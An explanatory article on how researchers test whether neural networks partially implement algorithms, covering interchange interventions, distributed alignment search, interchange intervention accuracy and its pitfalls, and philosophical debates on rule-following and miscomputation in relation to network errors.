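# Partial implementation of algorithms by neural networks and what it implies for their errors

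## How researchers test whether a network follows an algorithm

A neural network partially implements an algorithm when its internal computation follows the algorithm on some inputs, or to some degree, but not exactly on every input. Researchers study this in mechanistic interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour. They write down a short procedure with named steps, called a high-level algorithm, and test whether a trained network carries it out. Much of their interest is in the network's mistakes. A network that adds numbers by a recognizable method most of the time might give wrong answers exactly where the method breaks down. Someone who could see the breakdown inside the network could then predict or repair the error. This idea is plausible but may be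 wrong, and testing it requires a definition of "follows an algorithm" that a network can fail to meet.

### Activations, layers and attention heads

A neural network computes its output from its input through a long series of simple arithmetic operations, arranged in layers that each work from the output of the one before. Training sets the weights, which are the numbers the network multiplies by, and they then stay the same for every input. The numbers the network computes along the way, called activations, change with the input, so researchers have to look among them for an algorithm's intermediate results.

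Many of the experiments study transformers, the design behind today's language models, and they often use GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model from 2019. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream (768 numbers in GPT-2 small). Every layer contains an attention block and a feed-forward block, and each block adds its output to the list. The residual stream at any depth is therefore a sum of what all the earlier components produced, as the survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) explains. It is a convenient place to intervene because later layers take their input from it.

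Attention heads, the parts of an attention block, move information between tokens. For the current token, a head computes a weight for that token and each earlier one, uses the weights to mix the contents of their streams, transforms the mixture, and adds the result to the current token's stream. GPT-2 small has 12 heads in each layer. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's stream into a score for every possible next token.

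### Algorithms and networks as causal models

A causal model consists of variables, the values each can take, and a rule for each variable that computes its value from other variables. A blog post from the Stanford AI Lab gives the example of a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z, and always gets the sum right. One hypothesis is that the network first adds x and y, stores z separately, and then adds the two results. Written as a causal model, this hypothesis has two intermediate variables, S1 = x + y and w = z, and the output is S1 + w.

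Like the algorithm, the network is a causal model, but it has many more variables. Each activation is a variable, and the weights supply the rule for computing it. An intervention therefore means the same thing in both models: the experimenter sets a variable to a chosen value, regardless of what its rule would have produced, and leaves all the other rules unchanged. The experimenter can work out the effect on the algorithm by hand. Intervening on the network takes a few lines of code, which overwrite an activation partway through a run and let the remaining layers continue with the new value.

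Many studies read a network's activations without changing them, which is easier than changing them. They train a small classifier, called a probe, to recover some quantity from the activations. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) object that a probe establishes only a correlation. They construct a simple network in which a probe finds information that has no effect on the output.

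### Swapping one quantity inside a sum

An interchange intervention runs a network on one input, called the base, and replaces an activation with a value taken from the same network's run on a second input, called the source. An arbitrary replacement value would be hard to interpret because nothing in the algorithm specifies what it stands for.

In this example, the base input is (1, 3, 5) and the source input is (4, 5, 6). On the base, the algorithm computes S1 = 4 and outputs 9. On the source, it computes S1 = 9 and outputs 15. If the algorithm runs on the base with S1 set to 9, the value from the source, it outputs 9 + 5 = 14. The hypothesis is that some activation in the network, L3 in the Stanford example, stores S1, the sum of the first two numbers. To test this, the experimenter runs the network on the source and records L3, then runs it on the base and overwrites L3 with the recorded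 value. An output of 14 is fairly strong evidence for the hypothesis, because 14 is the wrong answer for both inputs, and the network would be unlikely to produce it unless L3 stored the sum of the first two numbers and the later computation used it that way.

Other outputs would point to other hypotheses:

| What the activation stores | Value from the source | Output after the swap |
|---|---|---|
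| x | 4 | 12 |
| y | 5 | 11 |
| z | 6 | 10 |
| x + y | 9 | 14 |
| x + z | 10 | 13 |
| y + z | 11 | 12 |
| x + y + z | 15 | 15 |
| nothing that affects the output | any | 9 |

A single swap isn't enough to identify what the network computes. An output of 12, for example, fits both x alone and y + z, so researchers would need a different pair of inputs to tell them apart.

Pairing S1 with L3 is an alignment, which here means a stated correspondence between an intermediate variable and some part of the network's activations. This is unrelated to giving AI systems the right goals. Results hold only for the alignment tested. Under a given alignment, exact causal abstraction holds when the network and the algorithm produce the same output after every interchange intervention, for every base, source and aligned variable. The aligned activations then play the same causal role as the algorithm's variables,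 and the network realizes the algorithm. In Geiger and colleagues' version of the sum, each number ranges from 0 to 9, so there are 1,000 inputs and a million ordered pairs of base and source for S1 alone, and the abstraction is not exact if the outputs differ for even one pair.

A stricter definition, which Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern published in 2019, also covers compatible interventions that no pair of real inputs would generate. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) point this out in *Parasite Features*, but work with base and source swaps as above. Experiments on trained networks mostly use only these swaps.

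A network built to meet the swap standard can meet it in full. In *Causal Abstraction for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) chose the weights of a small network by hand so that it would solve a task called hierarchical equality. The task is to take two pairs of shapes and answer "true" if the shapes match in both pairs or in neither. The algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then compares the two results. With three shapes there are 81 possible inputs, which give 6,561 combinations of a base with one source and 531,441 of a base with two. When checked with code, the network and the algorithm agreed on every combination.

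Researchers can apply the same test to language models. In an example from *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, the base input is 17 + 25 and the aligned variable is the carried digit, which is 1. The source input, 30 + 47, has no carry, so swapping its carry value into the base should change the model's answer from 42 to 32.

### Distributed alignment search

So far the alignment has paired a variable with particular neurons, but a network may not store variables that way. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with a two-neuron example. The network computes "p and q" correctly for all four inputs, with true coded as 1 and false as 0. It rotates the pair (p, q) by 20 degrees to get two activations, adds them, and outputs "true" if the total exceeds 1.8.

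Suppose the base input is (false, true), with activations of about −0.34 and 0.94, and the source input is (true, true), with activations of about 0.60 and 1.28. The obvious alignment pairs p with the first activation. Replacing p in the algorithm with its source value gives "true and true", so the output should be "true". Swapping the first activation in the network gives 0.60 and 0.94, which add up to 1.54. This is below the threshold, so the network outputs "false" and the test fails. But if the experimenter first undoes the 20-degree rotation, the first coordinate is p. Swapping that coordinate and rotating again gives 0.60 and 1.28, and the network outputs "true", matching the algorithm. The first test failed because the experimenter used the wrong axes, although the hypothesis was correct.

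In a real network nobody knows the right rotation in advance, and there may be hundreds of dimensions. Distributed alignment search, the method Geiger and colleagues propose, learns the rotation from data:

1. Choose a location in the network, such as the residual stream after a certain layer, and decide how many dimensions, k, the variable may occupy. Start from an arbitrary rotation.
2. Run the network on a base and on a source, and record the activations at that location.
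3. Rotate both lists of activations. Replace k coordinates of the rotated base with those of the rotated source.
4. Rotate the result back and let the network finish its run on the base.
5. Perform the corresponding swap on the algorithm. Its output is the target.
6. Measure how far the network's output lies from the target, adjust the rotation slightly to shrink the gap, and repeat over many pairs.

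Only the rotation changes during this training. The network's weights and the algorithm stay fixed. In symbols, if h_b and h_s are the base and source activations and R is the matrix whose k rows are the learned directions, the network continues from

h′ = h_b + Rᵀ(R h_s − R h_b).

The formula removes the base's component along the k directions, puts the source's component there, and touches nothing else.

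A learned rotation can find a much better alignment than a search through whole neurons. Geiger and colleagues trained a small network on hierarchical equality, this time without choosing its weights, and looked for the two comparisons, one within each pair. The alignment found by a brute-force search over groups of neurons agreed with the algorithm on 60% of swaps, and the neuron-by-neuron alignment closest to the learned rotation agreed on 73%. The learned rotation agreed on 100%, but all three figures were measured on the data used to train it.

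The method still requires the experimenter to choose which algorithm to test and where in the network to look for the variable. A poor result can mean that the network doesn't follow that algorithm, or that the variable is in another layer, takes up more than k dimensions, or has a form that no rotation isolates.

### Indirect object identification

Candidate algorithms are easy to think of for sums. To study ordinary language, researchers have often used a task that Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, call indirect object identification. The model receives an unfinished sentence, such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", and must predict the next word. The correct word is the name of the recipient, Mary, which appears only once. A three-step algorithm suffices: find the names, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one left. Wang and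 colleagues generated their sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and proposed a circuit of 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small that is responsible for most of the model's performance on the task.

The task can be written as a causal model in more than one way. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) uses a single yes-or-no variable, whether the repeated name is the first name in the sentence, and then picks the other name by its position. In the Mary and John sentence, the value is "no" because John comes second, so the algorithm outputs the first name, Mary. If the source is a sentence about Anna and Tom in which Anna is the giver, its value is "yes". Swapping that value into the base should make the model answer "John", the second name. The model should not answer "Anna" or "Tom", because the swapped variable encodes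 only the order of the names.

Reported error rates for GPT-2 small on this task differ widely. Over 100,000 sentences, Wang and colleagues found that it ranked the recipient above the giver 99.3% of the time, while *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7%. Different scoring probably accounts for much of the gap, since a model can rank Mary above John but a third word above both. In the data of Wang and colleagues, the recipient's name received an average probability of only 49%. The choice of measure affects how many errors researchers have to study, from fewer than one in a hundred sentences to about one in five.

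### Why exact agreement is rare

Researchers have found exact matches between trained networks and algorithms, mostly on small, artificial tasks. Geiger and colleagues found some of these matches, but they write that the ideal relationship "rarely obtains in practice" and is unlikely in networks trained on complex tasks.

Training rewards a network for correct outputs and usually doesn't constrain the steps in between, and most tasks can be solved in more than one way. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from logic. The formula "(a and b) or c" has the same truth value as "(a or c) and (b or c)" on every input, so a network that learns only from inputs and answers could compute either. Training would also allow the network to take a shortcut on some inputs and a longer route on others.

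In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 small until it perfectly added three numbers, x, y and z, each from 1 to 10. They then ran distributed alignment search at each layer. Through layer 4 they could locate x, y and z separately, and by layer 11 they could locate only the complete total. In between, every partial sum matched on some swaps and failed on others. The best fit was x + y, probably because the model processes text from left to right, so x is available at the position of y but z is not. The complete total matched at every layer, but that hypothesis is trivial because it includes no step between the inputs and the answer.

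Pîslar and colleagues conclude that the middle layers represent different quantities for different inputs. Their averaged scores are consistent with this but don't prove it, since an alignment that is slightly off on every input could also give middling scores. Either way, a network that never makes a mistake on its task can fail to match any of the obvious algorithms exactly.

Researchers need a way to describe a partial match between a network and an algorithm. They can use a number, such as interchange intervention accuracy (the share of swaps on which the network and algorithm agree), or specify the inputs on which the match holds. They also need to find out whether the network's errors occur where the match fails, but the standard experiments are poorly suited to this. *MIB* drops every example that the model answers incorrectly before testing begins. Li and colleagues do the same, to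 separate failures of the description from failures at the task.

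## When a wrong answer counts as a failure to carry out the algorithm

The idea that a network errs where it stops following its algorithm is closely related to a common assumption about why networks succeed. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) describe the assumption that a model generalizes (handles new cases of a task) if and only if it has acquired a mechanism that implements a correct algorithm for the task, provided such an algorithm exists.

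"If and only if" here means both that a model with such a mechanism will succeed on new cases and that a model that succeeds on new cases has such a mechanism. Researchers rely on the second claim when they search a successful model for the algorithm it uses. They also need it to predict errors, since it implies that a model without the mechanism won't succeed on new cases. Huang and colleagues base one of their methods on this claim. They reason that a model that is consistently right must have a systematic solution, so an answer it reaches without that solution deserves less trust.

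The claim about errors is that a network gives the right answer on inputs where it realizes a particular correct algorithm and a wrong answer on inputs where it doesn't, with few exceptions either way. This is harder to satisfy than the assumption, which is about a whole task and allows any correct algorithm. A network can get a single input right without realizing the named algorithm, by luck, from memory, or by using another correct method. For example, a network that adds x, y and z could start with y + z instead of x + y and still be right.

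### A version that is true by definition

One way of defining "realize" makes half of this claim true automatically. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, define implementation using a network L, an algorithm H and two translations between them. The translation τ turns a state of the network into values for the algorithm's variables. The translation ω turns an intervention on the network into the matching intervention on the algorithm. Their definition requires that

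τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

for every permitted intervention i, where "Run" stands for the values that all the variables take when the model runs. In other words, intervening on the network and then translating the result must give the same values as intervening on the algorithm directly.

When an intervention only sets the input, the equation requires the network's output to match the algorithm's. If the algorithm always gives the right answer, a network that gives even one wrong answer doesn't implement it, and we can tell this without looking inside the network. Swap tests also reveal such errors, because when the base and the source are the same input, the swap changes nothing, and any wrong answer disagrees with the algorithm's.

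The claim that a wrong answer is a failure to carry out the algorithm is informative only if it is about the algorithm's intermediate variables, not its output. If a network answers 10 for 1 + 3 + 5, the informative question is whether it also failed to compute 1 + 3 = 4. The variable also must not be too close to the answer. In a sum x + y + z, getting the full total wrong is nearly the same event as giving a wrong answer. But if the variable is x + y and its value is 4, ten answers are still possible when z can be any digit from 0 to 9.

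The other half of the claim is that the network is wrong wherever it doesn't carry out the algorithm. This isn't true by definition on either reading, because the network could reach the right answer through different steps.

### Four combinations

Suppose that swaps on many inputs have identified the activation that a network uses for x + y. On a single input, the network then realizes the algorithm if this activation holds the correct sum, whatever the final output. That gives four combinations, shown here for 1 + 3 + 5:

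| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Realized | Forms 1 + 3 = 4, adds 5 and outputs 9 | Forms 1 + 3 = 4, but a memorized answer outweighs it and the output is 10 |
| Not realized | Forms 3 + 5 = 8, adds 1 and outputs 9 | Forms 5 in place of 4, adds 5 and outputs 10 |

The claim is that a network usually gets the right answer if it forms the correct sum, and rarely does otherwise. This applies only when the algorithm it learned is correct, because some networks learn incorrect procedures and make errors by following them.

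Let e be the share of inputs that the network gets wrong, and u the share on which it doesn't realize the algorithm. The two mixed cases can both be rare only if e and u are almost equal. If u is larger, there aren't enough errors to account for every input on which the algorithm isn't realized, so the network must be right without the algorithm on at least u − e of all inputs. If e is larger, the network must be wrong despite the algorithm on at least e − u of all inputs.

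The GPT-2 model that Pîslar and colleagues trained to add three numbers is therefore a difficulty for the claim. It made no errors, so e is zero, and it reached the right answer some other way on any input where it didn't compute x + y. The failed swaps for x + y suggest, but don't prove, that there were such inputs.

We can still make the weaker claim that errors are more common on inputs where the network doesn't realize the algorithm. Suppose that, out of 1,000 inputs, a network gets 50 wrong and doesn't realize the algorithm on 200. At least 150 of those 200 answers must be right. But if all 50 errors are among the 200, the error rate is 25% on those inputs and zero on the rest, so checking the intermediate variable would be a very good way to find doubtful answers.

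### Missing, wrong and overridden steps

In an algorithm, the inputs determine the value of an intermediate variable, and that value helps determine the output. A fault in either connection can cause an error. With a missing step, the network never forms the variable. With a wrong value, the network forms the variable incorrectly, and later steps use it as they would a correct one. With an overridden step, the network forms the variable correctly, but something else in the network outweighs it in determining the output.

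Suppose again that the network answers 10 for 1 + 3 + 5. Two swaps can help tell these cases apart. The first copies the activation from the failing run into a run on (4, 5, 6), which the network normally gets right. The second copies the activation from a successful run whose first two numbers also add up to 4, such as (2, 2, 1), into the failing run.

| Source of the error | Failing run's activation copied into (4, 5, 6) | Activation for a sum of 4 copied into the failing run |
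|---|---|---|
| Missing step | An output that no particular sum explains | 9 if the later steps still use this activation, otherwise still wrong |
| Wrong value (5 in place of 4) | 5 + 6 = 11 | 4 + 5 = 9 |
| Overridden step | 4 + 6 = 10 | Still 10 |

Real results would be less tidy, since a competing influence may outweigh a variable only partly, and one run can contain several faults.

Missing steps and wrong values fit the claim about errors, because the intermediate variable is absent or incorrect. Overridden steps and mistakes in the final addition count against it, because the network has the correct value of x + y and still gives a wrong answer. A researcher who checked only that sum would expect the network to answer correctly. Huang and colleagues suspect that a model computes some variables in its early layers whether or not its answer is right. The repairs also differ, since supplying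 the correct sum fixes a wrong value but not an overridden step, which persists until someone weakens the competing influence.

### Kripke's argument about machines

All of this treats the algorithm as the standard and any departure from it as a failure. The philosopher Saul Kripke questioned whether facts about a machine can supply such a standard. His book *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) is mainly about what people mean by their words, and its central example is a person who has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. Kripke defines an alternative to addition called quaddition, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* gives as

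x ⊕ y = x + y if x and y are less than 57, and 5 otherwise.

The person's past answers fit both functions. The right answer to 68 + 57 is 125 if "plus" meant addition all along, and 5 if it meant quaddition. Kripke asks which fact about the person determines which function they meant. He considers a long series of candidates and rejects them all. One, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022), is that the person instantiates a machine whose operations embody addition.

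Kripke developed the point about machines in a 1984 lecture, which *Kripke on Functionalism* (Burgess, 2016) reconstructs from a transcript. Every physical machine has limited storage and eventually breaks down, so none would count as multiplying if that required outputting the product of any two numbers. The outputs a machine does give also fit other functions, such as one that gives the product for inputs below some astronomically large number and zero for the rest.

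Kripke objects to the natural reply that the machine would give the product if it were working properly, because "working properly" doesn't name a physical property of the machine. A machine malfunctions only relative to a program, and the same event can be a malfunction under one program and correct operation under another. People overlook this because somebody designed the machines around them with a particular program in mind. A machine that "just fell from the sky" would have no designer whose intentions could determine whether it was malfunctioning.

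The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who answers 10 to 6 + 5, 11 to 6 + 6 and 12 to 6 + 7. These answers alone don't show whether the person is making systematic mistakes in addition or correctly computing a slightly different function.

A trained network is somewhere between a designed machine and one that fell from the sky. Its developers decide which answers are right, so 10 is still a wrong answer to 6 + 5, despite Kripke's argument. But they usually don't choose the steps the network follows, so their intentions don't determine whether it carried out the ordinary method of addition incorrectly or an odd method of its own correctly.

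Stabler (1987), in *Kripke on functionalism and automata*, replies that the usual definition of computing a function survives Kripke's criticisms and doesn't have to be circular. If Stabler is right, there can be a fact about which function a machine computes. That fact still wouldn't settle which algorithm the machine uses, since many algorithms compute the same function.

### Miscomputation

Philosophers use "miscomputation" for cases in which a machine computes something but gets it wrong. *There Is No Such Thing As Miscomputation* (Dewhurst, 2020) reviews the main accounts. Under Gualtiero Piccinini's 2015 definition, a system miscomputes when it doesn't carry out every step of its intended procedure through to the correct output, so a machine that skipped a step but got the right answer by luck would arguably have miscomputed too. Piccinini bases the standard of correctness on the functions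 of the machine's parts. A component whose function is to compute AND malfunctions if it computes something else. He also allows that miscomputation can result from bad design, faulty manufacture, incorrect programming or incorrect use.

Fresco and Primiero (2013), in *Miscomputation*, classify errors by the level of design or implementation at which they arise, and argue that malfunction in the usual sense is only one type. They separate errors of functioning, in which the machine as built breaks down, from errors of design. By that division, nearly all of a neural network's wrong answers are errors of design, because the hardware multiplies and adds as it should and the output is what the weights determine. Floridi, Fresco and Primiero (2015), in *On malfunctioning software*, similarly conclude that a program, as distinct from a particular copy of it, can have unwanted side effects but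 cannot fail to do what it is supposed to do.

Dewhurst goes further and denies that anything miscomputes. Suppose an AND gate drifts until it behaves as an OR gate. Dewhurst holds that the gate's physical structure embodies its rule, so the rule has changed and the gate now follows the new one correctly. By the same reasoning, a network's weights embody a function, and the network computes that function correctly on every input, even when its answer is wrong.

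That is reasonable as a description of the weights, but it doesn't refute the claim about errors, which compares the network with a higher-level algorithm. The debate over miscomputation shows that "failure" means little until someone names the level of description and the standard, but it leaves open which algorithm should be the standard for a network that nobody designed step by step. Piccinini's appeal to function might justify a standard for the outputs, because training selects weights that produce correct outputs. It is hard to see how it would justify one for the intermediate steps.

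### Competence and performance

A distinction from linguistics shows how an algorithm can still describe a system that makes errors. In the 1960s, Noam Chomsky distinguished a speaker's competence, which is knowledge of the language, from performance, which also reflects things like distraction and limited memory. Similarly, someone who forgets to carry a digit in a long sum may still know how to add. If so, the circumstances explain the mistake, and the algorithm can still describe what the person knows.

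Without some restriction, this defence could excuse any number of errors, whatever algorithm was proposed. Geiger and colleagues restrict it by requiring competence to extend to new cases. They imagine a child who succeeds at hierarchical equality, the task of judging whether two pairs are both matched or both mismatched, when the pairs consist of shapes and faces. If the child has learned the general algorithm and can tell an up arrow from a down arrow, the child should also manage shapes and arrows. If not, they would conclude that the original test did not measure the intended competence, and that the child's internal state represents sameness only in a limited domain, at best. This restriction works well when the child fails on a whole class of inputs, but it gives less guidance on a few scattered mistakes among many successes.

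An overridden step seems to fit the distinction ideally, since the network has computed the right value and something interferes. Some philosophers have answered Kripke similarly, holding that a person is disposed to follow the rule but that other conditions sometimes mask this disposition, as padding masks the fragility of a glass. Handfield and Bird (2007), in *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks*, argue that this answer fails because some of the interfering dispositions are relatively permanent and intrinsic to the person.

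Their objection seems at least as strong for a network, because its fixed weights produce both the correct value and the interference. An experimenter can remove the interfering part and find that the network now gives the right answer. This shows that the network contains what it needs to carry out the algorithm, but not that the remaining part is its real ability and the removed part only a disturbance.

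### What evidence from inside the network adds

Two networks can give the same answer to every input and still respond differently when an experimenter swaps their intermediate values. Evidence from inside a network can therefore count against an algorithm that matches all of its answers, provided the experimenter is limited in how they may map the network onto the algorithm.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the need for a limit with a small circuit for hierarchical equality. The circuit compares the first pair and stores the result. It also computes the final answer directly from all four items, stores it, and copies it to the output. It never stores the result of comparing the second pair, but that result can be worked out from the two stored values. If that translation is allowed, the circuit implements the algorithm that makes two separate comparisons. Geiger and colleagues accept this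 as implementation in a minimal sense but doubt that it explains well how the circuit succeeds.

They also consider a network that follows the two-comparison algorithm almost perfectly. For one pair of different items, the network enters the state it normally enters when the items are the same, and it then gives the wrong label. They find it natural to say that the network misrepresents the pair as the same, which helps to explain the error. In the terms used above, this is a wrong value. The wrong label alone isn't enough to tell whether the fault lay in this comparison, the other one or the final step, but internal evidence can locate it.

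But Kripke's problem arises again at this level. A rival algorithm could contain a variable that behaves exactly like "these two are the same" except that it is also true for the one troublesome pair. The rival fits the network perfectly, so by Geiger and colleagues' definition the network strictly speaking implements the rival, and under the rival it has made no error.

They suggest reasons for preferring the original algorithm anyway. If a larger system treats the wrong answer as an error and tends to correct it, the original algorithm can serve as an ideal toward which the network is moving. That reason no longer applies once training has ended and the weights are fixed. The original is also simpler, and habitually choosing simpler algorithms may lead to better predictions. But Kripke, according to Burgess, complained that nobody had worked out the relevant measure of simplicity and that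 any human measure would itself need interpreting.

Predicting new errors seems to be a better test of which algorithm the network carries out. A rival algorithm built by listing each observed mistake as an exception will fit all past errors and predict no new ones. But a rival such as "add each column of digits and ignore the carries" predicts which other sums the network will get wrong and what it will answer. If those predictions hold up on sums that nobody used in devising the rival, it describes the network better than correct addition does, and the wrong answers come from carrying out the rival successfully.

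## Scoring how far an algorithm is realized

Most studies express a partial match between a network and an algorithm as a single number, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), which is the share of swaps after which the two give the same output. For an intermediate variable V aligned with activations L, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, define it as

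IIA = (1 / |X|²) Σ_b Σ_s 1[ A(b, V ← s) = N(b, L ← s) ].

X is the set of possible inputs, b is the base input and s is the source input. A(b, V ← s) is the algorithm's output on b when V has the value it takes on s, and N(b, L ← s) is the network's output on b after the matching swap, converted into one of the algorithm's possible answers. The bracket is 1 when the outputs agree and 0 when they differ. The sum runs over all |X|² ordered pairs, so swapping from s into b and from b into s are separate tests.

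A score of 100% over all pairs means that the algorithm with this one intermediate variable is an exact abstraction of the network under the chosen alignment. Geiger and colleagues hold that the higher the score, the more justified researchers are in reasoning about the algorithm in place of the network. This is a sensible rule of thumb, but how useful a score of 80% is depends on how the researcher calculated it and where the failures occur.

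### A network that is always right but scores 81.25%

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the score with a tiny network that computes "p and q", with true coded as 1 and false as 0. It has two activations,

h1 = 0.45p + 0.05q and h2 = 0.05p + 0.50q,

and outputs "true" if their total exceeds 1.

| p | q | h1 | h2 | Total | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 0.50 | 0.55 | 1.05 | true |
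| true | false | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.50 | false |
| false | true | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.55 | false |
| false | false | 0 | 0 | 0 | false |

All four answers are right. The proposed algorithm stores p in one variable and q in another, then outputs "true" if both are true. The alignment matches p with h1 and q with h2. Four inputs give 16 ordered pairs for each variable, so there are 32 swaps in total.

When the base is (false, true) and the source is (true, false), swapping p makes p true in the algorithm. Since q is already true, the output should be "true". In the network, h1 becomes 0.45 and h2 stays at 0.50, for a total of 0.95, so the network outputs "false". Two other swaps of h1 give a total of exactly 1.00, which doesn't exceed the threshold, so they fail as well. Three swaps of h2 fail in the same ways. The network therefore disagrees with the algorithm on 6 of 32 swaps, for a score of 26/32,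 or 81.25%.

Some swaps fail because each activation includes a small contribution from the other input. On (true, true), these two contributions of 0.05 raise the total from 0.95 to 1.05. A swap can remove one or both, which leaves the total too low. Geiger and colleagues then updated the weights once, training the network to give the algorithm's answer after a failed swap. This raised the score to 100% without changing any of the four ordinary answers.

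So a network can behave perfectly while realizing an algorithm imperfectly. On ordinary runs, h1 is at least 0.45 when p is true and at most 0.05 when p is false, so it always distinguishes the two. The swaps fail only when they create combinations of h1 and h2 that no single input produces. Treating each failed swap as evidence of a wrong value of p on an ordinary input would therefore predict errors that this network never makes.

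### Approximate causal abstraction

IIA is one of a larger family of measures. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, argue that high-level causal models usually describe a system only approximately. For example, the ideal gas law is inaccurate for real gases but still very useful. Their running example is a climate model that reduces wind speeds and sea surface temperatures across the equatorial Pacific to a few high-level states, one of which corresponds to El Niño. The model's predictions are informative but not exact.

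Geiger, Potts and Icard (2023), in *Causal Abstraction for Faithful Model Interpretation*, give a general recipe for measuring such an approximation. A researcher has to choose:

- a similarity function, which compares the network's state, translated into the algorithm's variables, with the state the algorithm predicts;
- a probability distribution over interventions, which determines how often each one counts;
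- a statistic, such as the mean, which turns the results into one number.

For IIA, the similarity is 1 if the outputs agree and 0 if they don't, and the statistic is the mean. If the algorithm is always right and the base and source are always the same input, IIA equals the network's ordinary accuracy.

Geiger and colleagues give an example in which the exact system adds two whole numbers and the approximate model rounds everything down to a multiple of 10. For 17 + 25, the exact sum is 42, which rounds down to 40, but the approximate model computes 10 + 20 = 30. It is wrong by 10 whenever the last digits add up to 10 or more, which happens for 45 of the 100 possible pairs of last digits. The mean error is therefore 4.5, as Geiger and colleagues report. The same approximation can also be scored by its worst error, which is 10, or by how often the two models agree, which is 55% of the time.

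Beckers and colleagues use the worst case, the largest distance over all permitted interventions. Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) report in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* that a 2023 measure by Zennaro and colleagues also takes the worst case, while two others from 2023 and 2024 take an average. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) defines an approximate match with a tolerance η, where η = 0 means an exact match. It proves that, under regularity conditions, η falls linearly as the training objective for the learned high-level model falls. Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, see no consensus on which notion of abstraction suits which situation.

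A worst-case measure suits someone who needs a guarantee on every input, but it works poorly with a yes-or-no comparison because one failed swap in a million gives the same result as a million failures. It is also hard to estimate, since the largest error in a sample may be far smaller than the largest error overall. An average is easy to estimate and changes gradually, but it can be excellent even when the network departs completely from the algorithm on a small group of inputs. Someone trying to explain rare mistakes may care most about that group.

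### How scoring choices change the result

The "p and q" network is small enough to score in several ways without changing the network, the algorithm or the alignment.

| Swaps counted | Successes | Score |
|---|---|---|
| All 32 | 26 | 81.25% |
| All 32, with a total of exactly 1.00 read as "true" | 30 | 93.75% |
| Only those that should change the output | 4 of 8 | 50% |
| Only those that should leave the output unchanged | 22 of 24 | 91.7% |
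| Only those with the same base and source | 8 of 8 | 100% |

Four of the six failures are ties, so 12.5 percentage points of the score depend on the rule for reading the output. The choice of swaps affects the score even more. Only a quarter of the swaps should change the output, because "p and q" is false for most combinations of truth values. The network passes nearly all the others, which test little more than whether the swap leaves the answer unchanged.

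The score also needs a baseline. A network that always outputs "false" agrees with the algorithm on 24 of the 32 swaps and scores 75%. A network that answers all four inputs correctly also scores 75% if its aligned activations have no effect on its output. A score of 81.25% is only two swaps above that baseline, out of a possible eight.

If the test includes only swaps that should change the output, inert activations score zero, but guessing can still earn credit. Four of these eight swaps should produce "true" and four "false", so a network that always outputs "false" scores 50%. The network with perfect behaviour also scores 50%, and it gets the same four swaps right.

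The baseline is much lower in tasks with many possible answers. Suppose a network correctly adds three digits, each from 0 to 9, and a researcher aligns x + y with an activation that has no effect on the output. A swap then agrees with the algorithm only if the base and the source have the same x + y, which is true of 6.7% of pairs. A score of 75%, which is no evidence on "p and q", would therefore be strong evidence in this task.

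### What a score of 71% can hide

An average also discards the pattern of failures. Suppose a network that adds three digits realizes the algorithm on a favoured 84% of inputs, and a swap succeeds only when both the base and the source are among them. With 1,000 inputs, 840 are favoured, so 840 × 840 = 705,600 of the million swaps succeed. The score is 0.84², or about 71%. Now suppose instead that 29.4% of all swaps fail at random, whatever the inputs. The score is the same, but the two networks differ in almost every other way:

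| Score for | Swaps fail outside a favoured set | Swaps fail at random |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 71% | 71% |
| Pairs with both inputs in the 840 | 100% | 71% |
| Pairs with a base in the 840 and any source | 84% | 71% |
| Pairs with a base outside the 840 | 0% | 71% |

The algorithm describes the network with a favoured set exactly on 840 inputs, and the other 160 are the obvious places to look for errors. It doesn't describe the network with random failures exactly on any large group of inputs. The two cases can't be told apart by the overall score, but they can be by averaging the results separately for each input. Methods that search for the favoured inputs make use of such differences between inputs.

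Even if a favoured set exists, its size depends on why swaps fail. If the activation holds the wrong value on some inputs but the later steps use any value correctly, only the source input matters, and a score of 71% means that 71% of inputs are favoured, not 84%. If both inputs matter, the share of unfavoured inputs is roughly half the shortfall from 100% when scores are high, so a score of 90% corresponds to about 5% of inputs. A researcher therefore can't subtract IIA from 100% and read the result as the share of inputs on which the network fails to carry out the algorithm.

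### Causal scrubbing

IIA measures how often a swap changes the output as the algorithm predicts. Another graded test measures how well the output survives replacements that shouldn't matter if the hypothesis is right. *Causal Scrubbing*, a series of posts from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, treats a hypothesis as a claim about which activations can be resampled without affecting behaviour. Its case studies were a small language model that continues repeated text and a model that classifies sequences of parentheses. *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, by Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, presents the method as a way to evaluate hypotheses about what information each part of a model contains and how the model combines it.

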